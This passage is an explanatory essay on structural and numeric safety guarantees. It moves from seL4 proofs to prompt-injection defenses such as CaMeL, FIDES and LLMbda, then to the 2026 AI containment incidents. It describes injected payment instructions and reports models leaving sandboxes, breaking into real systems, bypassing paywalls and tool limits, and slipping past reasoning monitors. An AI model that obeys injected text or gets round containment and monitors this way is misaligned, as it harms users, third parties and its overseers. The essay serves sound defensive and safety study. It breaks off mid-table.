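Time protection recovers a missing connection only if the hardware can clear all the relevant state, which the researchers found common processors cannot always do. It also does not cover programs that run simultaneously on different cores and compete for the same connection to memory. It does not stop a program from revealing its own secrets through how long it takes to answer a permitted request, or an attack in which the same program triggers the speculative read and times the result.

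### Proofs written by AI

Few projects could undertake such proofs when a small kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, working with its partner Theorem, it had used its language model Claude to write machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first found and patched bugs that would have made the proofs impossible.

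The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, while the proof, which is the part of the work that Claude now does, took 20 person-years. In the first and longer stage of the proof, about 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that stay true through every operation, such as that a list never loops back on itself. A proof checker can verify invariants however they were found, so if Claude makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof rather than giving a false guarantee.

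The new proofs establish much less per program than those for seL4, covering only selected security properties. For one library for RISC-V chips, they show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This covers more inputs than any amount of testing could, but it does not extend to longer inputs, programs with several threads, or programs that call the library in other ways. A program without memory errors can also still return wrong answers or leak a secret. The seL4 proofs, in contrast, cover every program that might run on the kernel.

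### From software to the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending such guarantees to what an AI system does in the world. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces either a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The verifier might examine the AI system itself, which is very hard for large neural networks, or only the plans and programs that the system produces.

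Goguen and Meseguer divided security work into four stages: find out what the users need, write it down as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. They said that only the last stage is purely mathematical, and most of the dispute about guaranteed safe AI concerns the other three.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs give certainty about symbols, not about the world they describe. The harms that people most want to exclude, such as an engineered disease, involve biology that nobody can model accurately enough and starting conditions that nobody can measure precisely enough. The history of seL4 supports part of this argument. People design and document processors, yet seL4's model of the processor left out the caches through which secrets leak, and a model of a city or a human body would leave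 out far more.

One reply is that a proof need not model the whole threat. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it obeys the required rules. A DNA synthesiser built on this principle would make only approved sequences, and its designers would have to model the machine but not the disease. Like the argument about Ann and the payroll, this one relies on a missing connection and has the same weak points. Somebody has to define which sequences are dangerous, keep attackers from tampering with the machine, and ensure that no unprotected synthesiser is available.

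Supporters also answer that a world model can be cautious instead of exact, by leaving open whatever its designers do not know. This caution can make a system less useful. Suppose a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by *a* metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2a) metres to stop. If the model allows any *a* between 4 and 8, the car has to keep a distance of 50 metres, although 25 would often be enough. If the road may also be icy, with *a* as low as 1, the distance rises to 200 metres, and the car is safe but of little use in traffic. The designers could add a sensor so that the car slows down when it detects ice, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor's reliability, which they would have to measure.

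Making proofs easier to produce weakens one objection to the programme, that verification takes too much work for anything but small and critical software. The proofs still need a world model and a specification. Both were comparatively easy to obtain for the library proofs of 2026, because a programming language has precise rules and "no memory error" has a precise meaning. "No serious harm to people" has no such precise meaning, and there are no equally precise rules for the situations it covers. Proofs about an AI system's effects are therefore most plausible where engineers already have good models, as they do for brakes, and least plausible for open-ended work among people.

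## Language-model agents: security that does not depend on the model

seL4 can safely run a hostile program because the program never gets more permissions than the policy allows. A language-model agent is harder to secure, because the component that reads a stranger's text also acts with the user's permissions. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that read files or send money. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model, which builds its prompts, runs its tools and passes data between them.

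Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in the file bill.txt. In the simplest design, the harness adds the file's text to the same conversation as the user's request, and the model decides what to do next. If an attacker has added an instruction to the file to send $5,000 to a different account, the model may obey it. Putting instructions into data that the model was only supposed to read is called *prompt injection*.

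The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a website passes to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking which part of the text is data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions. The agency suggests treating a model as a "confusable deputy", an assistant that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority.

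### Why a filter gives only a numeric guarantee

A developer can train a model to ignore injected instructions, or add a filter that checks whether incoming text looks like an attack. Both defenses depend on how a particular model or classifier judges particular words, so the developer has to measure how well they work. Willison (2025), who named prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%.

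Measured resistance to attacks has improved a lot. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. In a more general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

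Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, 15 would have raised the success rate to about 95%. Every attempt therefore probably failed in some scenarios, while a few were enough in others, so no single percentage describes how safe the model is.

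### The dual-model pattern

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. The *planning model* receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. The planning model refers to the quarantined model's answers by variable name, without reading them.

```
request --> planning model --> plan ------> tool calls

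^

|
bill.txt --> quarantined model --> answer -----+
```

No path leads from the file to the plan. If the user asks for a summary of recent payments and the plan contains no call that sends money, nothing written in a payment's description can cause a transfer. This holds however easily the quarantined model can be manipulated. If the plan contains branches, the file can influence which one runs but cannot add new ones.

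The diagram still has a path from the file to the tool calls, through the answer. If the plan is to pay a bill, an attacker who controls the file can supply the account number. Willison credits researchers at Google DeepMind with pointing out this flaw. In their example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who changes the notes can have the document sent elsewhere, even though the agent follows its plan exactly.

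### CaMeL: following one payment

The researchers' own system, CaMeL (2025), closes this path by tracking where each value came from. The planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. For the bill, it might write:

```
bill    = read_file("bill.txt")
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", bill)
amount  = ask_quarantined("How much is due?", bill)
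send_money(account, amount)
```

A special interpreter runs this program and attaches a label to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the label lists the value's sources and who may read it. Here we need only the sources:

| Value | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| the file name | the user's request | yes |
| bill | the file | no |
| account | the quarantined model's reading of the file | no |
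| amount | the quarantined model's reading of the file | no |

Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, which allows or denies the call. If the policy for send_money requires a trusted recipient, it denies this payment whether or not the file is malicious, because it checks only the labels, not the account number.

Suppose the user instead asks the agent to pay the amount in bill.txt to an account number given in the request. The planning model copies the number into the program, so its source is the user and the payment goes through. But the guarantee covers only what the policy checks, so if the policy checks only the recipient, a tampered file can still change the amount.

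### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

Microsoft's FIDES applies the same idea to an agent that chooses its next step as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from rules for combining labels. Anything computed partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Only people allowed to read both of two documents may read a text based on them.

Nobody can tell precisely which parts of a conversation influenced a model's reply, so the reply gets the combined label of the whole conversation. Once an ordinary agent has read one untrusted email, it therefore spends the rest of the conversation unable to take any action that requires trust. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planner only the variables' names.

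Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the hidden text contains. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested by email, the planner must find out whether there is such a request. It can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. A policy may accept that answer because one bit is too little to convey new instructions, though an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

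Costa and colleagues guarantee confidentiality only for *explicit flows*, in which the agent copies secret data or computes something from it. Their guarantee does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of action. For example, if an agent emails an accountant only when the user's balance is low, even a blank email reveals something about the balance. Ruling out such leaks would require noninterference, the property proved for seL4. They consider noninterference too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects.

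The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. The researchers had labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were certain to cover the attacks in the test. In a real deployment, somebody has to decide which fields an attacker could reach, and they have no such list of attacks to work from.

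### LLMbda and its noninterference theorem

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that flow tracking is easy to get wrong, and describe flows that earlier systems failed to track. They propose LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Each value and each conversation with a model has a label. When a program sends a message to a model, the message's label is added to the conversation's label. If the model replies with code, that code runs under the conversation's label, so its results are at least as restricted as everything the model had received.

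A program can also start a fresh conversation for untrusted text and then return to the old one, so the dual-model pattern is one way to write an agent rather than a fixed part of the system.

The central theorem covers every program in the language and any language model. It concerns an observer who may see values with some labels but not others. If a program is run from two starting points that differ only in data hidden from the observer, the observer sees the same results with the same probabilities, apart from differences caused by runs that produce no result. To apply this to attacks, we choose an observer who sees only trusted values. The contents of bill.txt are then hidden, so changing them cannot change any value that the program still labels as trusted.

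The theorem has to be about probabilities because a model can reply differently to the same prompt. The exception for runs without a result is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a program outputs A or B as a trusted value, and an attacker chooses among three versions of a file:

| | A | B | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| File 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| File 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

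The theorem allows a program to behave as in the first two rows, because the rows would be identical if the unfinished runs with file 2 had ended in B. It does not allow the first and third rows together, because A is more likely with file 3 and finishing more runs can't lower that probability. In general, if we take the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome, their sum must be at most 1. For files 1 and 2 it is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and for files 1 and 3 it is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

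A run that a policy check stops also counts as producing no result. An attacker may therefore be able to prevent a payment, and anyone who notices that the agent stopped may learn something. If a program always finishes, the probabilities must be exactly equal.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define an imaginary version of each run that skips a computation as soon as its label goes beyond what the observer may see. This version never uses the hidden data, so it behaves identically from both starting points. A skipped computation cannot get stuck, so each visible result is at least as likely in this version as in either real run. The probabilities in this version also add up to at most 1, so the two real runs satisfy the condition in the table.

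The proof assumes almost nothing about the model except that its reply probabilities add up to no more than 1, so the theorem holds even if the model is badly trained or hostile. The seL4 proofs are similar in that they hold for any user program.

### What checking in Lean adds

Garby and colleagues wrote the language, its interpreter and the proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Machine-checking matters here because the proof has many cases. The skipping version of the language alone has 76 rules, and overlooking one could leave a flow untracked.

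Lean also ties the theorem to the software people run. CaMeL's rules for labels exist only as Python code, so an auditor has to infer the system's guarantees from it. LLMbda includes a theorem about the interpreter that calls the model. It states that if the model's replies follow the assumed probabilities, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that the noninterference theorem describes.

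Lean does not check whether a developer has labelled the data sources correctly or put the right check in front of each tool. The experiments below simulated the bank and its tools inside the language. Garby and colleagues name this as a limitation, because a real agent would exchange data with software that LLMbda does not track.

### Endorsement

A strict policy denies the payment in bill.txt even when the bill is genuine. LLMbda permits such tasks through *endorsement*, an instruction that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. If the plan endorses the account number from the file, send_money accepts it.

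Two properties limit the damage. First, Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data does not weaken the protection of secrets, whatever an attacker puts in that data. Second, an endorsement has no effect in code that already has an untrusted label. If malicious text in a file leads a model to write code that endorses the attacker's account number, the number stays untrusted. This protection fails if the file's text has already been endorsed, so Garby and colleagues also describe a stricter form of endorsement that cannot be applied to the same value twice.

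Endorsement brings back some dependence on the model. Without endorsement, even a compromised planning model can't get an untrusted account number past the check. The planning model decides what to endorse before the agent reads any untrusted data, so an attacker can't influence those decisions through the file, but the model can still endorse too much because nothing in the language prevents it.

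### The AgentDojo banking results

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Agents often need several attempts to write a working plan. If the agent learned from errors on real data, those errors would make the next plan untrusted. Randori therefore practises on invented data first and writes its final plan before it accesses the real account.

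The test combined 16 tasks with 9 attacks, giving 144 pairs. Each of three models ran every pair three times, for 1,296 runs. Randori resisted the attack in all but two runs.

The researchers also ran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | not tested | 70.8% |
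| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | not tested | 37.5% |

With 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL with its policies off could be chance. The drop when CaMeL's policies are turned on is larger. Part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with policies on comes from Randori's deliberately less strict policies. The MiMo column gives a rough estimate of that part: Randori without endorsement completes about 17 percentage points more of the tasks than CaMeL with policies on, and endorsement adds another 10.

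### Attacks that the plan's shape stops

Garby and colleagues divided the 144 pairs into two groups. In the first group, of 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. For example, an attacker cannot steal money if the task is to summarise transactions. The dual-model pattern normally stops these attacks without any labels.

In the other 47 pairs, the plan may already contain everything the attack needs. For example, a plan to pay a bill includes a payment, and the attacker only has to change the recipient. In such cases, the plan's structure allows the harm, and only tracking the data can rule it out.

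The grouping assumes an ordinary plan. With its policies off, CaMeL failed to stop the attack in two runs in the first group, both on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a small program that could carry out any instruction in the file using any of the tools. The file's contents could therefore control every tool, even though they had not influenced the plan.

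The second group is a weaker test of flow tracking than it looks, because CaMeL resisted 279 of the group's 282 attacks even with its policies off. The benchmark's attacks therefore seldom succeeded even where labels were needed to rule them out, and an attacker who studied the plan might do much better. The experiment shows that useful agents can run under LLMbda's restrictions, but the theorem is the reason to expect them to withstand new attacks. Garby and colleagues are also cautious about their own scores. They calculate that even a perfect result on 47 pairs is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%, because repeated runs of a pair are not independent.

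### The two failures

Both successful attacks on Randori occurred with GPT-5.2 as the model and involved the same pair of user request and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. The plan endorsed the account number from the file, and the agent sent the money. Without that endorsement, the check would have blocked the payment.

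The theorem held in both runs. The user had asked the agent to let the file determine the payment, the plan permitted that flow, and the label system carried it out correctly. The system treats an honest bill and a forged one identically, as text from a file that the user said to follow. According to Garby and colleagues, the original CaMeL evaluation had a failure of the same kind, which its researchers excluded from the attacks they set out to prevent.

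Restricting endorsement to a short list of values would help a little. If the agent could pay only one of eight saved accounts, the file could influence the choice by at most 3 bits and could not introduce a stranger's account. But the file could still lead the agent to pay the wrong saved account, and the agent could no longer pay a new supplier.

A trusted value can also lead to a bad decision. In one AgentDojo task, FIDES had to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, so FIDES hid them from the model. The model judged a payment suspicious because it was large, and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. Costa and colleagues note that this broke no policy, since the decision used only trusted data.

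### The cost of strict policies

How much a strict policy costs depends on the tasks. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads. They also measured how many tasks FIDES completed with GPT-4o as its model:

| Tasks | Share that depend on what the agent reads | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
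| Office | 5.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 42.9% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

The checks reduce utility more when more tasks depend on what the agent reads. Many of the blocked banking tasks required the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, and prompt injection attacks rely on the same behavior. These tasks fairly count as lost utility for users who want them done, but a policy that allowed them all would give little protection.

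Hiding data from the planner reduced task completion more than the policy checks did. An ordinary agent without policies completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, compared with 65.0% for FIDES with its policies off, partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Better models should reduce this loss, though they cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids. When Costa and colleagues switched to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score on the travel tasks with policies on rose from 41% to 68%.

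Systems usually handle blocked actions by asking the user to approve them. Willison warns that people who get too many requests start approving everything, and then the protection depends on how tired they are. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make exceptions rarer and narrower. The system can send a temporary copy of the agent to read an untrusted document, so that the main conversation keeps its permissions. If an action still needs approval, a person or program authorised by the policy can grant it for that exact call only.

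In tests, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of simulated workplace and security tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a copy under an attacker's control can still return a false answer from the permitted list, so somebody has to decide when to trust such answers, as with endorsement.

### Why one layer of checks may not be enough

All of these designs control what information may influence an action. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Their example is a care robot with instructions to visit three rooms and bring water if residents need it:

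- Before it sets off, a check can show whether the plan follows the user's instructions and the home's rules.
- Once the robot observes its surroundings, a second check can find that one room is closed for a medical procedure.
- Only while it is moving can a third check detect a resident stepping into the corridor.

A perfect check on the plan cannot make up for a missing check on the corridor. The argument about timing is structural, but the guarantees that Bensalem and colleagues propose for the layers are numeric. If each layer works with probability 0.99, all three work with probability at least 0.97 (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2), even if their failures are related. Engineers would have to estimate these probabilities from the agent's behaviour and re-estimate them whenever they replaced the model. LLMbda's theorem needs no such update, but it does not cover closed rooms.

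The argument is strongest for machines that move. A purely digital agent has no physical surroundings to monitor, but it can face a similar problem if the world changes between planning and acting. For instance, a colleague may pay the bill in that interval, and no label on the account number would show this.

### Several agents together

Bensalem and colleagues leave multi-agent systems as an open problem. One difficulty is that agents read each other's messages. If one agent reads bill.txt and tells a second agent which account to pay, the second agent's harness must record that the account number came from a file. Otherwise it will treat an untrusted value as trusted because another agent sent it. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a person with the authority to give it, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) works on extending CaMeL's protection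 to multi-agent systems.

Harm can also arise when every label is correct and every agent follows its rules. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each amount is within the budget. If both agents spend at the same time, the total is $105,000. Neither agent can detect the problem, because each has access only to its own part of the system. The harm arises partly because no connection carries information about one agent's spending to the other.

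One structural fix is to give each agent a fixed limit of $50,000. The total can then never exceed the budget, whatever the agents do, but the second agent can't make its $60,000 purchase even when the first spends nothing. Sterling instead lets agents only propose spending, and a central component that sees the whole budget approves or rejects each proposal. The second agent can then make its purchase whenever enough money is left. Sterling proves that the system stays within its declared limits even if prompt injection makes the agents propose arbitrary actions. This protects the budget as long as no agent has another way to spend and the declared limit is right.

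## AI containment incidents of 2026: the design compared with the running system

The guarantees for language-model agents assume that an agent can act only through the tools its harness provides. Developers make a similar assumption when they train or test a model in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. If no path leads from the model to the outside, the model cannot cause harm outside. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, all reported that models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. In some cases the running system had a connection that was missing from the design, while in others the connection was deliberate.

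### A connection missing from the design

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training a research model on search tasks. The model's web traffic should have gone only to a stored copy of the web, but the model contacted a public chatbot on the live internet.

```
As designed:   model --> stored copy of the web      internet

As running:    model --> stored copy of the web
                 |
                 +-----> internet
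```

OpenAI had a *safety case* for this training, a structured, evidence-based argument about its risks. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's account of its two assumptions, that the model had no route to the live internet and that monitoring would detect any route the model did find. The first assumption was structural, and a gap in the network restrictions made it false. The second, which was numeric, held this time. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

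A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had described OpenAI's new procedure for such alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the run immediately. By that rule, the stop came about two hours late.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, although IANS reports that the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. The model acted before training had changed its behaviour, and no barrier stopped it.

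This was OpenAI's second such failure in three months. In July, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

Anthropic began its own search after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had also broken into real systems. The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which they had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected. Claude therefore did not have to break out of the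 environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Meta disclosed a similar case, also caused by an outside tester's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

The open connection was hard to discover from the models' behaviour. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access, and found three incidents across six runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. The search also missed a set of transcripts with internet access. When Anthropic checked these in August, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other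 case of similar severity.

Harmless transcripts don't establish that a sandbox is sealed, because a connection can be open without any model having misused it. It is much easier to test for the connection directly than to infer its absence from transcripts. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. This check would catch a connection left open by mistake, but not necessarily an unknown flaw in the sandbox software.

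Reviewing the design does not rule out such flaws either. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test network whose security design had been reviewed and where nobody had planted a way in. AISI built it to test whether models could find one anyway.

### A permitted connection put to another use

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that in AISI's earlier test of Claude Mythos 5, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, so the connection was not a forgotten one. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

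A correct diagram of this test includes the path from the model to the internet, so it already shows that harm is possible. The mistaken assumption was about how the model would use the connection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions in AISI's testing. OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. AISI discovered the behaviour itself and no longer enables internet access by default.

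In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases of four kinds:

- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It got around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

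Anthropic had observed these actions during evaluations and internal use. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. The company judged the impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

Such a case can reveal an error in one party's diagram but not in another's. Anthropic had given Claude access to the web, so its diagram already had the relevant arrow. The owner of a site that charges for its data presumably believed, wrongly, that no path led to the data without payment.

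A model without internet access can still use its remaining connections in unintended ways. In OpenAI's September run, the model guessed that its task came from a known benchmark. It found the benchmark's files in the stored copy of the web, which it was allowed to read, and searched them for the answer.

### Restrictions that were only instructions

A sentence in a prompt does not block a connection, so, like a filter against prompt injection, it gives only numeric assurance.

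In the four Anthropic incidents, the intended barrier was missing, and all that remained was a statement that Claude had no internet access, which was a false description rather than an instruction. Anthropic believes the statement contributed to the harm, because a model that trusts it may mistake real systems for part of the simulation. The company now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still gives the right guidance if someone has left the connection open.

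A stated limit is still only an instruction. Anthropic tested how models behave in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

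The effect of clearer information also varies between models. Anthropic replayed parts of the original incidents with changed evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when it saw clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Replacing the model doesn't restore a missing connection, but it does mean the developer has to measure again how well the instruction works.

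### Remedies that remove connections

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes isolation the main safeguard during research. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, frontier training now runs without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. In response to the September incident, OpenAI also added blocks in two independent layers.

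If these barriers work as designed, the structural argument holds again, however capable or badly trained the model is. Having several layers makes the argument more robust, because only one of them needs to be intact. Suppose each of two layers has a 1% chance of containing a gap. If the gaps are independent, the chance that both layers have one is 0.01%. If a single mistake can open both, it may be as high as 1%. These percentages concern whether the running system matches the design, which the diagram doesn't show.

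Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a connection the designers overlooked stays closed unless somebody opens it. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators allow one connection by default, to the interface through which the model runs, and require evaluators to keep the access keys outside the sandbox. The diagram should include this connection too, since a model could use it in unintended ways.

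OpenAI's structural argument covers only the first of the three stages in its plan:

| Stage | Where the model runs | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Outside isolation, with access to the internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | In products for the public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

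When OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, it regains many of the connections that research isolation had removed. The company requires a safety review before that step, but because those connections will return, the review has to rely on evidence about how the model behaves.

### Continual testing and fast shutdown

OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack the isolation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Engineers can add each newly found connection to the diagram and then remove it from the system.

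A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If 1,000 attempts produce no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a training run with 100,000 tasks would have about 300 escapes. The bound also assumes that the model in training behaves like the tested models, but a more capable model may find an escape path that they missed.

The second numeric safeguard is to stop the model quickly. OpenAI's new Control Room, a central system for managing research jobs, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The model's output also stops if the Control Room becomes unavailable. The monitoring system now has to halt a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

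If detection had taken just as long, this system would have ended the September run within about 15 and a half minutes of the model reaching the internet. Fifteen of those minutes would have passed before the alert. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35-second delay to zero, but earlier detection would shorten the exposure far more. A shutdown also can't recall a message that the model has already sent.

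A model's reasoning can also cause detection to fail. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents it had found, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. An offline monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A diagram of such a monitor needs an arrow from the model's reasoning to the monitor's verdict. A rule that stops a job whenever traffic reaches a public address does not depend on the model's explanation, but it does require monitoring all the traffic.

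OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The September incident suggests that safety cases should at least require engineers to test the shutdown, and each connection the design assumes is absent, on the system that will actually run.

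### Gaps in the public record

Anthropic's October report does not name the affected organisations and omits some detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check the company's judgement that the impact was minimal. The short descriptions also do not always show whether Claude got past a technical barrier or ignored an instruction. To check a containment argument, an outsider would need the network plan and the running system's configuration, which companies have good security reasons to keep private.

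Independent investigators can see some of this material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published their own reports on OpenAI's July incident. METR has also agreed with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four capture-the-flag incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

Such checks matter because a company's first account can be wrong. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and reported that Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements.

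## Neural networks: properties that hold for every setting of the weights

The connections inside a model form a structure, as do the connections around it that were involved in the containment failures of 2026. A neural network's *architecture* fixes which numbers the network computes from which others, and by what kind of operation. Training only sets the *weights*, the adjustable numbers in those operations. An engineer can build a property into the architecture that survives any further training. The engineer can instead train the network first and then prove the property for the resulting weights, but that proof is a numeric guarantee, which lapses when the weights change.

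### A brake that never weakens with speed

Suppose a network decides how hard a car should brake, given its speed s and the closeness c of an obstacle. The force should never fall when either input rises. A function with this property is *monotone*. Here is a two-layer network that has it, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise:

h₁ = ReLU(e^a₁ · s + e^b₁ · c + k₁)

h₂ = ReLU(e^a₂ · s + e^b₂ · c + k₂)

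force = e^v₁ · h₁ + e^v₂ · h₂ + k₃

Training can set every a, b, v and k to any number, positive or negative, but the weights are exponentials, so they are always positive. If s rises, both sums in brackets therefore rise. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so neither h₁ nor h₂ falls. The force is a positive combination of h₁ and h₂, so it doesn't fall either. The same argument works for c.

To see what training can and cannot do, let the weights on speed be 2 and 0.5, the weights on h₁ and h₂ be 0.5 and 1, k₁ be −1, and everything else be zero. Now let a training step subtract 0.9, either from the free parameter v₁ or, in an ordinary network, from the weight on h₁ itself:

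| | Weight on h₁ | Force at speed 1 | Force at speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
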